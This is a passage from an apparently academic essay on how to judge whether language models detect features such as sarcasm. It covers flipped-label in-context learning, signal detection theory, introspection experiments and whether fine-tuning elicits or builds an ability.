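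Eight examples may also be too few. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model learned flipped labels for financial news, but needed many more examples than it took to adopt a persona. According to *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), even models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters learned flipped labels from examples. It is therefore too strong to say that small models cannot do this, although the task is clearly hard for them. Changes to the weights also matter. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that instruction tuning weakened the ability to learn flipped labels from examples, and that training on arbitrary labels restored it. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports better results on a flipped task from fine-tuning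 than from examples alone.

### How a model follows a reversed label

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured how strongly the examples influenced a model's answer compared with the words' ordinary meaning. They gave Qwen3 base models of four sizes twelve labelled sentences and a new one to classify, for instance as about animals or food. The margin in the table is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the label that fits the examples to the probability of the other label. A positive margin means the model tends to follow the examples.

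| Qwen3 base model | Usual labels | Invented labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 2.18 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 1.62 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 2.43 | 1.05 |

The examples and the meanings of the words favour the same answer when the labels are the usual ones, and opposite answers when the labels are flipped. Half the sum of the two margins therefore estimates the effect of the examples, and half the difference estimates the effect of the meanings. These are about 3.9 and 2.8 in the largest model. In the smallest, both are about 1.1, so they cancel out when the labels are flipped. A small model that doesn't flip its answers may still be using the examples, but not strongly enough to overcome what the words normally mean.

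Gao and Gao also traced how the examples affect the model's answer. At each label in the prompt, the model stores the label together with the class of the sentence before it. It then classifies the new sentence and copies the labels stored with the same class. In the 4-billion-parameter model, replacing one example sentence with one of the other class reduced the margin by 2.87 on average, while replacing it with a different sentence of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08. So the model uses the same classification of the new sentence whichever label it prints, and flipping the labels changes only the last step. The researchers tested short sentences, two classes and base models of up to 8 billion parameters, and larger models might work differently.

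In the column for invented labels, such as "foo" and "bar", the sentences and classes are the same, but the model also has to learn from the examples which label goes with which class. The smallest model's margin falls from 2.18 to 0.32, which means it favours the right label by only about 1.4 to 1. The largest model still favours it by about 11 to 1. An experimenter who used only invented labels would greatly underestimate how well the smallest model can distinguish animals from food.

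### Sensitivity and the response criterion

A prompt can change how well a model's answers separate two kinds of input, or it can change how readily the model says "yes". Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgements, measures these separately. It assumes that each input produces some amount of evidence, which we can think of as a single number, and that the judge says "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. For inputs with the feature and inputs without it, the evidence follows two normal distributions (bell curves) of the same width. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations, and the response criterion c is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between them:

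d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

H is the hit rate and FA is the false-alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.023) is about −2.

Suppose a researcher gives one model the same comments with three different prompts. In prompt A, the researcher asks whether each comment is sarcastic. In prompt B, the researcher adds that the model should say "yes" only if it is certain. In prompt C, the researcher tells the model to say "no" to sarcastic comments and "yes" to sincere ones.

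| Prompt | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.023 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.16 | 0.84 | −2.0 | 0 | −0.68 |

The model is equally sensitive under A and B, but if δ is 0.5, it meets the stable-response criterion under only one of them, because it is more cautious under the other. For a given d′, the difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate is largest when c is 0 and shrinks as c moves away from 0 in either direction. At a d′ of 2 and a c of 2, the difference would be only 0.16.

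Under prompt C, the model passes if R is "no". d′ is the same size as under A but has the opposite sign, because the answers are reversed. A change in c can't reverse them, since moving the threshold never makes "yes" more common for sincere comments than for sarcastic ones. Someone who wants a verdict that doesn't change with harmless changes of prompt could therefore set a minimum for the size of d′ instead of for the simple difference. The drawback is that d′, unlike the simple difference, depends on assumptions about how the evidence is distributed.

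### When the assumptions fail

One of these assumptions is that the two distributions have the same width. Suppose instead that the evidence for sincere comments has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the evidence for sarcastic comments has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. For a threshold t, the formula then gives

d′ = (2 − t)/2 + t = 1 + t/2.

d′ is 1 at a threshold of 0 and 2 at a threshold of 2, so a prompt that only made the model more cautious would seem to have doubled its sensitivity.

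Prompt B's results could also come from a model that detects nearly every sarcastic comment in American English and none in Indian English, if the sarcastic comments are split evenly between the two. The formula would still give that model high sensitivity and a high threshold for answering "yes". A researcher can tell these cases apart by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to "yes". If the model only has a high threshold, this probability will usually be higher for the sarcastic comments it missed than for sincere ones. If it can't recognise sarcasm in Indian English, there will be no such difference within that dialect.

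Perfect scores cause another problem, because z is infinite at 0 and 1. A common correction adds half a response to each count and one to each total. If a model correctly classifies 20 sarcastic and 20 sincere comments, its corrected d′ is about 4.0. With 200 of each, it is about 5.6, although the model made no mistakes in either test.

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by using graded responses. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen input with the feature gets a higher score than one without it. It doesn't depend on any threshold, and if the two sets of scores are normally distributed with equal variance, it converts to sensitivity as d′ = √2 · z(AUC). In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) used this method to measure how well language models could judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI. Laubrock also tested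 whether signal detection theory suits such models by telling them that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. The theory predicts that this should change the response criterion, c, but not d′, and the results approximately matched that prediction.

### Blindsight and cautious answers

People with blindsight have damage to the visual area V1 and say they see nothing in part of their visual field. Stanbury (2020), in *Do we have Unconscious Perception?*, describes a patient, DB, who denied seeing a striped circle in his blind field. When pressed to guess whether the stripes were horizontal or vertical, he was right 90% to 95% of the time. He easily meets the stable-response criterion if R is his guess, but not if R is the statement "I can see it". Burge accepts that patients like DB perceive, because their responses involve constancies of motion, location and size.

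Some sceptics, including the philosopher Ian Phillips, reply that such patients may see faintly but answer conservatively, reporting only what they see clearly. On this view, DB's denials and guesses are related in the same way as the answers to prompts B and A. He would probably have to be extremely cautious. Guessing correctly 90% of the time, with no preference for either answer, corresponds to a d′ of about 2.6. Someone with that sensitivity who acknowledged only 1% of the stimuli would have a c of about 3.6. This comparison is rough because telling horizontal stripes from vertical ones is a different task from telling a circle from nothing. A fair test would measure d′ for the same distinction with both kinds of answer.

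Caution can't explain every case. Stanbury also describes DF, who lost much of her conscious vision to carbon monoxide poisoning. She guessed the angle of a slot no better than chance, but she turned a letter correctly when posting it through the slot. Guessing at chance means her d′ was 0, which a different threshold can't raise. The information must have reached her hand without reaching her guesses. Melvyn Goodale and David Milner, who studied her, attribute this to separate brain pathways for guiding action and for awareness. When rewording a question makes a language model more accurate, the model may have become less cautious, or the new prompt may have given its answer access to information it lacked under the old prompt.

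### Wording, order and examples

In Laubrock's pilot study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were cautious about calling messages AI-written. The models wrote short German chat messages, then both judged these alongside messages from students. With all five prompts, GPT-5.4 recognised at most 7% of its own messages as AI-written, and Claude at most 14%. But when Laubrock ranked the messages by the models' confidence, Claude's AUC was between 0.69 and 0.90 (a d′ of roughly 0.7 to 1.8), so it could distinguish the messages much better than its yes-or-no answers suggested. GPT-5.4's d′ was lower, at roughly 0.1 to 0.9.

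The main experiment used six open base models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions. Their one-word answers were often almost useless because, in 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. The order of the two options could matter more than the text. The base version of OLMo 2 chose "AI" for 89% of the chat messages with one order and for none with the other. An experiment that used only one order would measure little except the effect of that order. Laubrock therefore averaged the models' preferences over both orders and calculated d′ from the averages.

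Sensitivity (d′) depended on the prompt. Laubrock compared each base model with its post-trained version on three collections of texts, making 18 comparisons. The average absolute difference in d′ between the two versions was 0.43. Putting the question before the text instead of after it changed this difference by an average of 0.30. Post-training lowered d′ with all three prompt wordings in only 8 of the 18 comparisons, so a study with a single prompt could have reached the wrong conclusion about many individual models.

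Labelled examples made a larger difference. On the chat messages, adding 16 examples to the prompt raised d′ from −0.21 to 0.48 for the base version of Gemma 3 4B and from −0.68 to 0.15 for Qwen3 8B, so the prompt alone reversed the direction of the mapping in both models. Two examples hardly helped. Laubrock points out that the examples only show a model which properties go with which label in the texts at hand, and don't give it a new ability.

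The negative values look like those of prompt C, but nobody had told these models to reverse their answers. With its own chat format, the post-trained Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.30 on newspaper articles, which means it tended to rate articles by a person as more AI-like than those by an AI. Under the stable-response criterion, which accepts any R, "human" could count as Qwen3's response to AI-written text, but that would be too generous because the reversal wasn't stable across kinds of text. For example, the post-trained Gemma 3 12B had a d′ of −1.09 on the chat messages and 0.27 on textbook summaries.

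The models were probably responding to style. In the chat messages, most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and low readability as signs of AI, although the messages by AIs used relatively more verbs. A fixed preference like this will correlate positively with AI authorship in one collection and negatively in another. A negative d′ can therefore mean that a model detects the feature but has swapped the labels, or that it responds to something else that is more common in the opposite class. Testing the same prompt on several kinds of text helps distinguish these cases, because a model that has only swapped the labels should swap them on every kind of text.

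### Asking about a planted concept

Some researchers have asked language models about their own internal states. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic described experiments in which he added the activation pattern for a concept to a Claude model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, the strongest model reported an injected thought and correctly named the concept in about a fifth of trials, and it almost never reported one when he had injected nothing. The formula works the same way here, except that F is a fact about the model's activations rather than a property of its input.

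The wording of the question also seems to matter. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reported in 2026 that a Qwen model usually denied that anyone had planted a concept in it, but acknowledged it far more often when the prompt included an explanation of how a model might notice this. The data may not be able to show that the explanation made the model more sensitive.

Suppose a model reports a planted concept in 2% of trials with one prompt and in 40% with another. In 100 trials without a planted concept, it makes no false reports with the first prompt and one with the second. The second prompt gives a d′ of about 2.1. If the model were equally sensitive but more cautious under the first prompt, its false-alarm rate would be about 1 in 54,000. A researcher would need tens of thousands of control trials to distinguish that rate from 0, so 100 trials are too few to tell whether the second prompt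 changed d′ or only c.

Planting a concept may also make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Asking unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no" would test for this. Naming the right concept seems like better evidence than a bare "yes", but amplifying a coffee feature makes a model write about coffee anyway, so the model could say "yes" for some other reason and then name coffee because of the steering. The answer is more convincing if the model reports something unusual before it has written anything about the concept.

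### Doing either of two things

Scott Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames, a mathematical description of agents and their environments, includes a much stronger criterion. An agent has a set A of options, the environment has a set E of possible states, and each option a and state e together produce an outcome a·e. For a feature F that depends only on the environment, the agent observes F if and only if, for any two options a₀ and a₁ in A, there is an option a in A such that

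a·e = a₀·e whenever F holds in e, and a·e = a₁·e whenever it doesn't.

Garrabrant's definition requires that, for any two things the agent can do, it can also do the first if F holds and the second if not. The stable-response criterion requires only one response that depends on F.

This requirement includes flipped labels. Suppose a model can call every review "positive" and can also call every review "negative". To observe whether a review is favourable, it must also be able to call favourable reviews "positive" and the rest "negative", and to do the reverse. A model that can sort reviews correctly but can't reverse the labels fails. The definition allows no mistakes, so real models need a graded version, such as one that requires a difference of at least δ for each of these mappings. If the test sets were balanced, text-davinci-002 scores 0.81 with correct labels and 0.55 with flipped ones,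 so it passes when δ is 0.5. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.84 and 0.25, so it fails at the same threshold.

The Llama result doesn't settle whether the model can reverse the labels, because Krishna Kumar tried to reverse them only with examples. A direct instruction to call favourable reviews "negative" might have worked. To show that a model lacks an option, a researcher would have to try every admissible prompt. The same difficulty arises for a claim that a model detects a feature under some condition.

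It is harder to say what a language model's options are. If the agent is the model with its weights and prompt fixed, and its answers aren't random, its only option is to answer each input as it does. Any two options are then the same, so the definition is satisfied for every feature, including those to which the model doesn't respond. We could avoid this by treating the different prompts as the options, but the model doesn't choose its prompt, so the agent that observes the feature would be the model together with the person who writes the prompts.

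The definition also seems too strict for simpler systems. A toad can turn towards a worm or away from a large object, but presumably it can't turn away from worms and towards everything else. DF could turn a letter to match a slot but couldn't name the slot's angle. Most people would still say the toad detects something about the worm and that DF's visual system detects the angle. Garrabrant's definition is more useful as an account of when information is freely available for an agent's choices. A language model that can write a poem if a comment is sarcastic, and translate the comment if it isn't, has the information more freely available than one that can only answer "yes" or "no".

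### Rules supplied in the prompt

A direct instruction can tell the model how to recognise the feature as well as which labels to use. It may then seem that the person who wrote the rule did the detecting. Block similarly argues that the cleverness of his table of conversations belongs to its programmers. One reply is that the prompt is the same for every comment, so it can't by itself indicate whether a particular comment is sarcastic. The answers can differ between comments only because the model responds to something in the comments, and what it has to respond to depends on the rule.

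| What the prompt supplies | What the model has to tell apart |
|---|---|
| only the word "sarcastic" | sarcastic and sincere comments |
| "sarcastic means praising something the writer dislikes" | praise and criticism, liking and disliking |
| "sarcastic comments end in /s" | comments with and without that ending |
| a list of the sarcastic comments | comments on the list and all others |

With the definition in the second row, the model must still work out for itself how to recognise that a writer dislikes something, which is most of the difficulty. With the third rule, it only has to find the characters "/s". Many Reddit users mark sarcasm this way, so the model's answers might meet the stable-response criterion for sarcasm in a collection of such comments, but it would be detecting the mark. With the list, it only has to match strings, and it would fail on any sarcastic comment that isn't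 listed.

Researchers can test how much the answers depend on the rule by making it misleading. They could tell the model that sarcastic comments are those with more than 20 words, then test it on a set in which half of the sarcastic comments and half of the sincere ones are that long. The model is applying the supplied rule if its answers follow length, and using what it learned in training if they still follow sarcasm. A mixture of the two would resemble Gao and Gao's results, in which the examples and the meanings of the labels each had a separate effect on the answers.

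*Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) separates applying a rule from finding one. Wu imagines two systems that classify devices by whether each has a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge. Both start with the rule "trigger and charge" and apply it correctly to all 16 combinations. Both can also adopt a new rule, such as "trigger or gate, and charge", when someone states it in full. But only one can work out the new rule from labelled devices, even though six well-chosen examples are enough to identify it among the six possible rules. Testing how well the systems apply a rule they already have would not reveal this difference.

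The systems' equal skill in applying a rule is still a real ability, and Wu thinks we should credit it. Most people learn concepts from others without repeating the discoveries behind them. A birdwatcher who learns from a field guide that a chaffinch has white wing bars can detect chaffinches by seeing the bars herself, although somebody else discovered the sign. Similarly, a model that applies a supplied rule detects the features the rule mentions, and with the rule in its prompt, it may detect the thing the rule defines. This doesn't show that the model could have found the rule itself, or that it would still detect that thing without the rule in its prompt.

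Flipped-label experiments give the model examples instead of a stated rule, but the model learns little from them. In Gao and Gao's experiments, it had to work out that "foo" went with animals and "bar" with food. It could already distinguish sentences about animals from sentences about food, so the examples only showed it which label to use. To test whether a model can acquire a new distinction from its prompt, a researcher would need classes that it can't already separate, such as groups of invented devices sorted by a rule that appears nowhere in its training text. If the model sorted new devices correctly after a few examples, it would have found the rule itself, and there would be little reason to credit the detection to the person who wrote the prompt.

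## Fine-tuned models: was the detection there before?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, whereas prompting does not, so an improvement after fine-tuning is harder to interpret. In Gole and Miranskyy's sarcasm tests, Llama-2-13b-chat scored about 0.02 on the stable-response criterion, while a fine-tuned version of Llama-2-13b scored 0.67. The original network may already have separated sarcastic comments from sincere ones, so that training only had to connect this distinction to the words "yes" and "no", or training may have created the distinction.

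If h(x) is the network's activations for comment x at some layer, and r is everything the later layers do with them, the answer is r(h(x)). On the first explanation, h already separated the two kinds of comment and training changed r. On the second, no part of the network separated them before training. Someone who sees only the answers can't tell which explanation is right, because a network that fits the first and a network that fits the second could give the same answers as each other both before and after training. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) calls the two processes eliciting and teaching, and points out that both can start from the same performance. There are also cases in between, such as a network that already detects praise and dislike separately and learns from fine-tuning to combine them.

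### Counting letters

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to look inside fine-tuned networks, using tasks simple enough for them to know what the original network could do. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, they trained a small transformer on strings of letters. Among other tasks, it learned to count how often a given letter occurred, with a marker at the start of each string specifying the letter. They then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b. In different versions of the experiment, b had been the letter to count in 0.1%, 10% or 30% of the original counting exercises.

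They also planted a shortcut. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than it had a's, so a network could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one. Networks that had rarely been trained to count b's before fine-tuning mostly did this, and failed on strings without the shortcut. Networks with more of that training learned to count b's properly, unless the shortcut worked in every fine-tuning string. Fine-tuning can therefore connect the output to an existing detector of something else, a possibility that the two explanations leave out.

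Jain and colleagues call such a thin addition to an intact ability a "wrapper". After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, which limits how far each training step moves the weights, they removed 5 to 15 neurons, and the network became better at counting a's again and worse at counting b's. In most conditions, they could still read the number of a's from the fine-tuned network's activations with a linear probe. The main exception was a larger learning rate combined with little earlier training on b, so fine-tuning sometimes did more than add a wrapper.

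The researchers then trained the networks to count a's again. For comparison, they gave the same training to a network that had originally learned to count b's.

| Network | Training steps until it counted a's well |
|---|---|
| Had counted a's, with more practice on b | 100 to 1,000 |
| Had counted a's, with little practice on b | about 3,000 |
| Had originally learned to count b's | 4,500, and only at the larger learning rate |

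The comparison is strict, because a network that can count one letter has a head start on counting another. But learning in 3,000 steps is not much faster than learning in 4,500, so the first row is much stronger evidence of an intact ability than the second.

Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that wrote short children's stories. They fine-tuned models that could write plot twists until the models wrote fewer of them, then trained them to write twists again. They also gave this last stage of training to a model that had never been trained on stories with twists. The table shows one of several ways they removed the twists.

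| Share of stories with a twist | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with twists trained out | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Model with no earlier twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The two models behaved alike at the start and roughly alike at the end, but one changed much faster in between. The percentages that Jain and colleagues report are imprecise. Nearly all are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may come from only 16 stories. If so, the gap at 30 steps is nine stories against five. Their measurements of prediction error are more convincing. Within 30 to 300 steps, the error of the models with twists trained out fell to a level that the comparison models never reached.

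These experiments show that a network can stop responding to a feature while keeping what it needs to respond again. They can't show that this usually happens when an ordinary language model improves, because Jain and colleagues had put the abilities there themselves. Nobody knows in advance whether Llama-2-13b had a sarcasm detector.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

More recent work looks for features that fine-tuning created or removed in models that other people had trained. One tool is the crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but covers two models at once. Each learned feature has one activity level aⱼ, shared by both models, and a separate direction in each:

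h_base ≈ Σ aⱼ dⱼ(base) and h_chat ≈ Σ aⱼ dⱼ(chat).

A feature can be present in the base model even when a crosscoder gives its direction there a length of zero, which makes it look as if fine-tuning created the feature. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, at the middle layer. A standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but many of them were also in the base model.

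The crosscoder can make this mistake because its training penalises long directions. If a feature matters only a little in the base model, dropping it there can give a lower training loss than keeping it. The crosscoder may also rebuild the same information in the base model from other features. To check for this, Minder and colleagues measured how strongly each feature's chat-model direction was present in each model's activations. A base-to-chat ratio near 0 meant that the feature was specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 meant that both models had it equally. They then trained a crosscoder that limits how many features can be active instead of penalising long directions, which largely removed the problem. It still found features specific to the chat model, including some for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

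This is good evidence that fine-tuning can create new directions, but a new direction isn't necessarily a new detector. The base model may contain the same information in a more scattered form, or at a layer that the crosscoder didn't cover. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a crosscoder can also miss what a narrow fine-tuning changed, because only a limited number of features can be active and these tend to be ones that both models share. The paper adds a training term that rewards the crosscoder for reconstructing the difference between the two models.

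*Reviving Your MNEME* (2025), which compares models in a similar way, reports signs that fine-tuning progressively suppressed or removed features of the base model. Suppression and removal look the same if the only evidence is that a feature no longer shows up. Retraining, as Jain and colleagues did, could help distinguish them, because a suppressed feature should return much faster than one the model has to learn again.

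### What a model would do if it "tried"

Some philosophers would say that the original model could detect sarcasm all along if it would have done so under the right circumstances. The traditional conditional analysis holds that a person is able to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts Harding and Sharadin's version of this idea, on which a machine learning model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

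Harding and Sharadin count an output as an attempt at a task if it is best explained as directed at that task, without assuming that models have intentions. In their behavioural test, changes to the input that matter to the task should change the output, and other changes should not. If a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?", replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. A model instructed to print 57 whatever the question would get this sum right but fail the test, because it would still print 57 when 23 was replaced with 24.

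An evaluator using their method discards the outputs that aren't attempts and calculates how often the remaining ones succeed. In the sarcasm results, Llama-2-13b-chat probably answered "yes" to nearly everything, so replacing a sarcastic comment with a sincere one would seldom have changed its answer. Most of its answers were therefore not attempts to detect sarcasm, so its 51% accuracy doesn't show that it couldn't detect it.

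Harding and Sharadin take a model to be its architecture and weights, and treat the prompt as one of the background conditions. On their account, a model has a capability if its attempts reliably succeed in at least one set of conditions, which is the most generous of the three quantifiers. Requiring an attempt keeps this from being too generous, since a model that looks up the answers in its prompt is directed at copying rather than at detecting sarcasm. They think examples in a prompt can help by getting the model to attempt the right task, while asking it to reason step by step makes its attempts more likely to succeed.

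Fine-tuning is different because it changes the weights, which by their definition produces a different model. They still accept success after a little fine-tuning as indirect evidence about the original model. They also think that training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests usually changes what it tries to do without changing what it can do.

### Objections to the conditional analysis

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) discusses a counterexample from Keith Lehrer. A man has a pathological aversion to small red sweets. He would succeed in taking one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose it, so it seems wrong to say that he is able to take one. Harding and Sharadin face the same problem with a model whose training has worked so well that no prompt can get it to attempt a task. The conditional might still be true of the model, although most people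 would say the ability had gone. They suggest requiring that some action leading to success be practically available to the model, which for a language model means that it has a reasonable probability of producing the necessary text.

With that repair, a network could lose a capability while keeping nearly all of the machinery behind it. Philosophers have a similar example, a crystal glass stuffed with packaging, which is still fragile but wouldn't break if struck because the packaging masks its fragility. The few neurons that stopped Jain and colleagues' networks from counting a's are rather like the packaging, except that they are part of the network. Removing them changes the weights, so Harding and Sharadin would have to say that the restored ability belongs to a different model. Abilities could instead be treated as dispositions, which can be masked, but Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue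 in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that such accounts inherit some problems of the conditional analysis.

The behavioural test also fits detection less well than addition, because testing whether a model is trying to detect something is nearly the same as testing whether it detects it. A model can try to add two numbers and get the sum wrong. But if its answer changes when the sarcasm is removed from a comment and stays the same through every irrelevant change, the answer already depends on sarcasm. Almost the only way the model could still fail is by swapping the labels.

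Discarding the other outputs can then make a model look better than it is. Suppose a researcher has 500 sarcastic comments in American English and 500 in Indian English, each with a sincere version. A model classifies every American pair correctly and outputs "no" for both versions of every Indian one. The Indian outputs don't count as attempts because they never change, so the model succeeds in all its attempts while missing half of the sarcasm. Harding and Sharadin warn against trusting a result when a model attempts the task on only a narrow range of inputs, as in this case. They also accept that behaviour may not establish what an output is directed at, in which case researchers have to intervene on the model's internal states.

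### How many examples did it need?

How quickly a model learns from fine-tuning is also evidence about the original model. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that training on just 1,000 examples raised a model's reasoning performance to that of OpenAI's o1-preview. It concludes that the ability to reason was already in the pretrained weights and that the examples only taught the model to write out its reasoning.

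Donoway and colleagues explain why so few examples might be enough. If a model already has several candidate rules for a task, a single well-chosen example can rule out all but one. They mention the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both correct replies. One example shows the model which kind of reply to give, but we wouldn't say it taught the model to add.

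However, fast learning doesn't prove that the ability was already there. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) analyses a simple network that is fine-tuned on a feature absent from its pretraining. The network can form a new neuron for this feature, leaving the old ones intact, from a number of examples that grows in proportion to the input size. Learning the whole task from scratch takes a number that also grows with the number of features. A pretrained network may therefore learn something new much faster than a network with random weights.

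For this reason, a comparison with a random network isn't enough. The comparison also needs a third network with similar pretraining but without the feature in question, like Jain and colleagues' model that had never been trained on a plot twist. The table below gives invented results for three experiments, showing the number of examples before each network's accuracy on a balanced sarcasm test jumps from 50%, where it starts and stays for a while, to 92%.

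| Starting weights | Sarcasm detector already there | Sarcasm detector built | Related detector reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ordinary text | 10 | 600 | 10 |
| Pretrained on text without sarcasm | 600 | 600 | 10 |
| Random | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

In all three experiments, the ordinary pretrained network learns at least ten times faster than the random one, so comparing those two can't show which explanation is right, but the middle row can. If removing sarcasm from the pretraining text makes learning much slower, the ordinary network had learned something specific to sarcasm. If the networks pretrained with and without sarcasm both need 600 examples, pretraining gave only general help. If both need only 10, fine-tuning probably used a detector that the network had been able to build from sincere text alone, such as one for exaggerated praise. This result would resemble the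 network that counted a's and added one.

Donoway and colleagues measure the amount learned in bits. Before the network trains on each example, they calculate the cost of the correct label as ℓᵢ = −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the network gives to that label. If L is the average cost of a new example for the finished network, the excess description length is

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L).

A network that guesses between two labels has an average loss of 1 bit per label. One that is right 92% of the time, and is 92% confident in its answers, has a loss of about 0.4 bits. If a network guesses for 10 examples before its accuracy jumps to 92%, its EDL is therefore 10 × 0.6 = 6 bits. If it guesses for 600 examples, its EDL is 360 bits, and for 6,000 examples it is 3,600 bits. Fine-tuning that teaches a network to detect a feature should generally produce a larger EDL than fine-tuning that elicits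 a detection already there.

The total can be misleading if the network also has to learn how to answer. Suppose that at first it gives "yes" and "no" a combined probability of only 1%, with the rest going to continuations of the conversation. Encoding each label then takes about 7.6 bits. If the network needs 10 examples to learn both the format and the connection to its sarcasm detector, the EDL is about 72 bits instead of 6, although it has learned nothing more about sarcasm. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer or putting the outputs into a standard form. The training procedure also has to be the same for every network, since a different learning rate can change the total.

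The control without sarcasm is the hardest to carry out, because someone would have to remove sarcasm from an enormous collection of text, which requires a good sarcasm detector, and then pretrain a second model. This is possible with children's stories but very expensive with a large language model. A random network needs no pretraining, and it can at least show when a task is so easy that learning it quickly isn't evidence of an earlier detector. But random weights can also contain a useful detector by chance, as the face-selective units in untrained networks show.

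### Transfer, and measurements taken beforehand

Testing a model on unfamiliar inputs can help when a full set of controls is impractical. If a model fine-tuned only on sarcastic comments about American politics immediately recognises sarcasm in Indian film reviews, the fine-tuning examples are unlikely to have supplied everything it needed. Failure on the reviews would be weaker evidence, because fine-tuning might have either built a narrow detector or connected the output to only part of an existing broad one.

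*Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this kind of transfer in six pretrained image networks. The largest gains came on ImageNet, the photograph collection at the centre of the study, and on altered versions of it. Gains were much smaller and varied more on three collections with other, finer categories. Some of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar data, where even fine-tuning on category names alone briefly raised a semantic capability score from about 13.9 to peaks between 15.6 and 17.7. However, the study defines acquisition as the highest score during fine-tuning minus the score before it. Fine-tuning can raise the score by eliciting an existing capability or by teaching a new one, so a positive result does not show which occurred.

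The most direct evidence comes from examining the model before anyone fine-tunes it. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) did this with medical terms and their identification codes. The pretrained model knew some pairs only weakly, so its most probable answer wasn't reliably the right code. This latent knowledge was the strongest predictor of how quickly fine-tuning made the model produce the code. A study of sarcasm could use the same design, with a probe on the original model's activations and a suitable control task, although learning a code is different from detecting a feature.

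Even a successful probe wouldn't show that the fine-tuned model uses the information. Researchers could test this by combining the two versions of the network. If the original computes r(h(x)) and the fine-tuned version computes r′(h′(x)), where h and h′ are the earlier layers and r and r′ the later ones, they can feed the original's activations into the fine-tuned version's later layers and record r′(h(x)). If this hybrid separates sarcastic from sincere comments as well as the fine-tuned model does, training didn't need to change the earlier layers. The split should come as late in the network as possible, because r′ could otherwise contain a new detector. If the hybrid fails, the result is harder to interpret, since fine-tuning may have changed the form of the activations r′ takes as input without adding any information.

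### The original weights, the prompt or the fine-tuned model

Whether "the model" could detect sarcasm before fine-tuning also depends on what counts as the model. The next table shows the result of applying the criterion, with δ at 0.5, to the two clearest of the invented experiments. An accuracy of 92% gives a difference of 0.84, which meets the criterion.

| System | Sarcasm detector already there | Sarcasm detector built |
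|---|---|---|
| Original weights with the ordinary prompt | does not detect sarcasm | does not detect sarcasm |
| Original weights with the best admissible prompt | detects it if some prompt connects the detector to the answer | probably does not |
| Earlier layers of the original network | detect it | do not |
| Fine-tuned model | detects it | detects it |

Both networks get the same result in the first and last rows, which describe only behaviour. Those rows are enough for someone who wants to filter sarcastic comments, because the fine-tuned model can do this regardless of how it learned to. The earlier layers matter to someone who wants to explain why it succeeds. In ordinary pretraining, a state that distinguishes sarcasm would help the model predict how people reply to a comment, so the state could have the function of carrying this information before anyone asked the model for a "yes"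 or "no".

The second row separates the networks only if the right prompt exists. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. If a network had an intact sarcasm detector that neither prompting nor steering brought out, this definition would class it with a network that had to build one from nothing. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) instead uses the probability of success, with one threshold for tasks that are practically impossible for a model and another for those it solves reliably. This leaves a middle range for models that sometimes succeed. For yes-or-no questions, though, the lower threshold would have to allow for guessing, since random guessing is right half the time.

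*Abilities* distinguishes general from specific abilities with the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from any court. She has the general ability to serve but isn't in a position to do so. A model with a working sarcasm detector and an unsuitable prompt is similar, and a better prompt is like handing her a racquet. A model that has to build its detector is more like someone who has never played. The comparison is less clear for a model that has the detector but needs 10 examples of fine-tuning to use it, because the model's weights have to change, even if only slightly, whereas the player needs no further training once she has a racquet.

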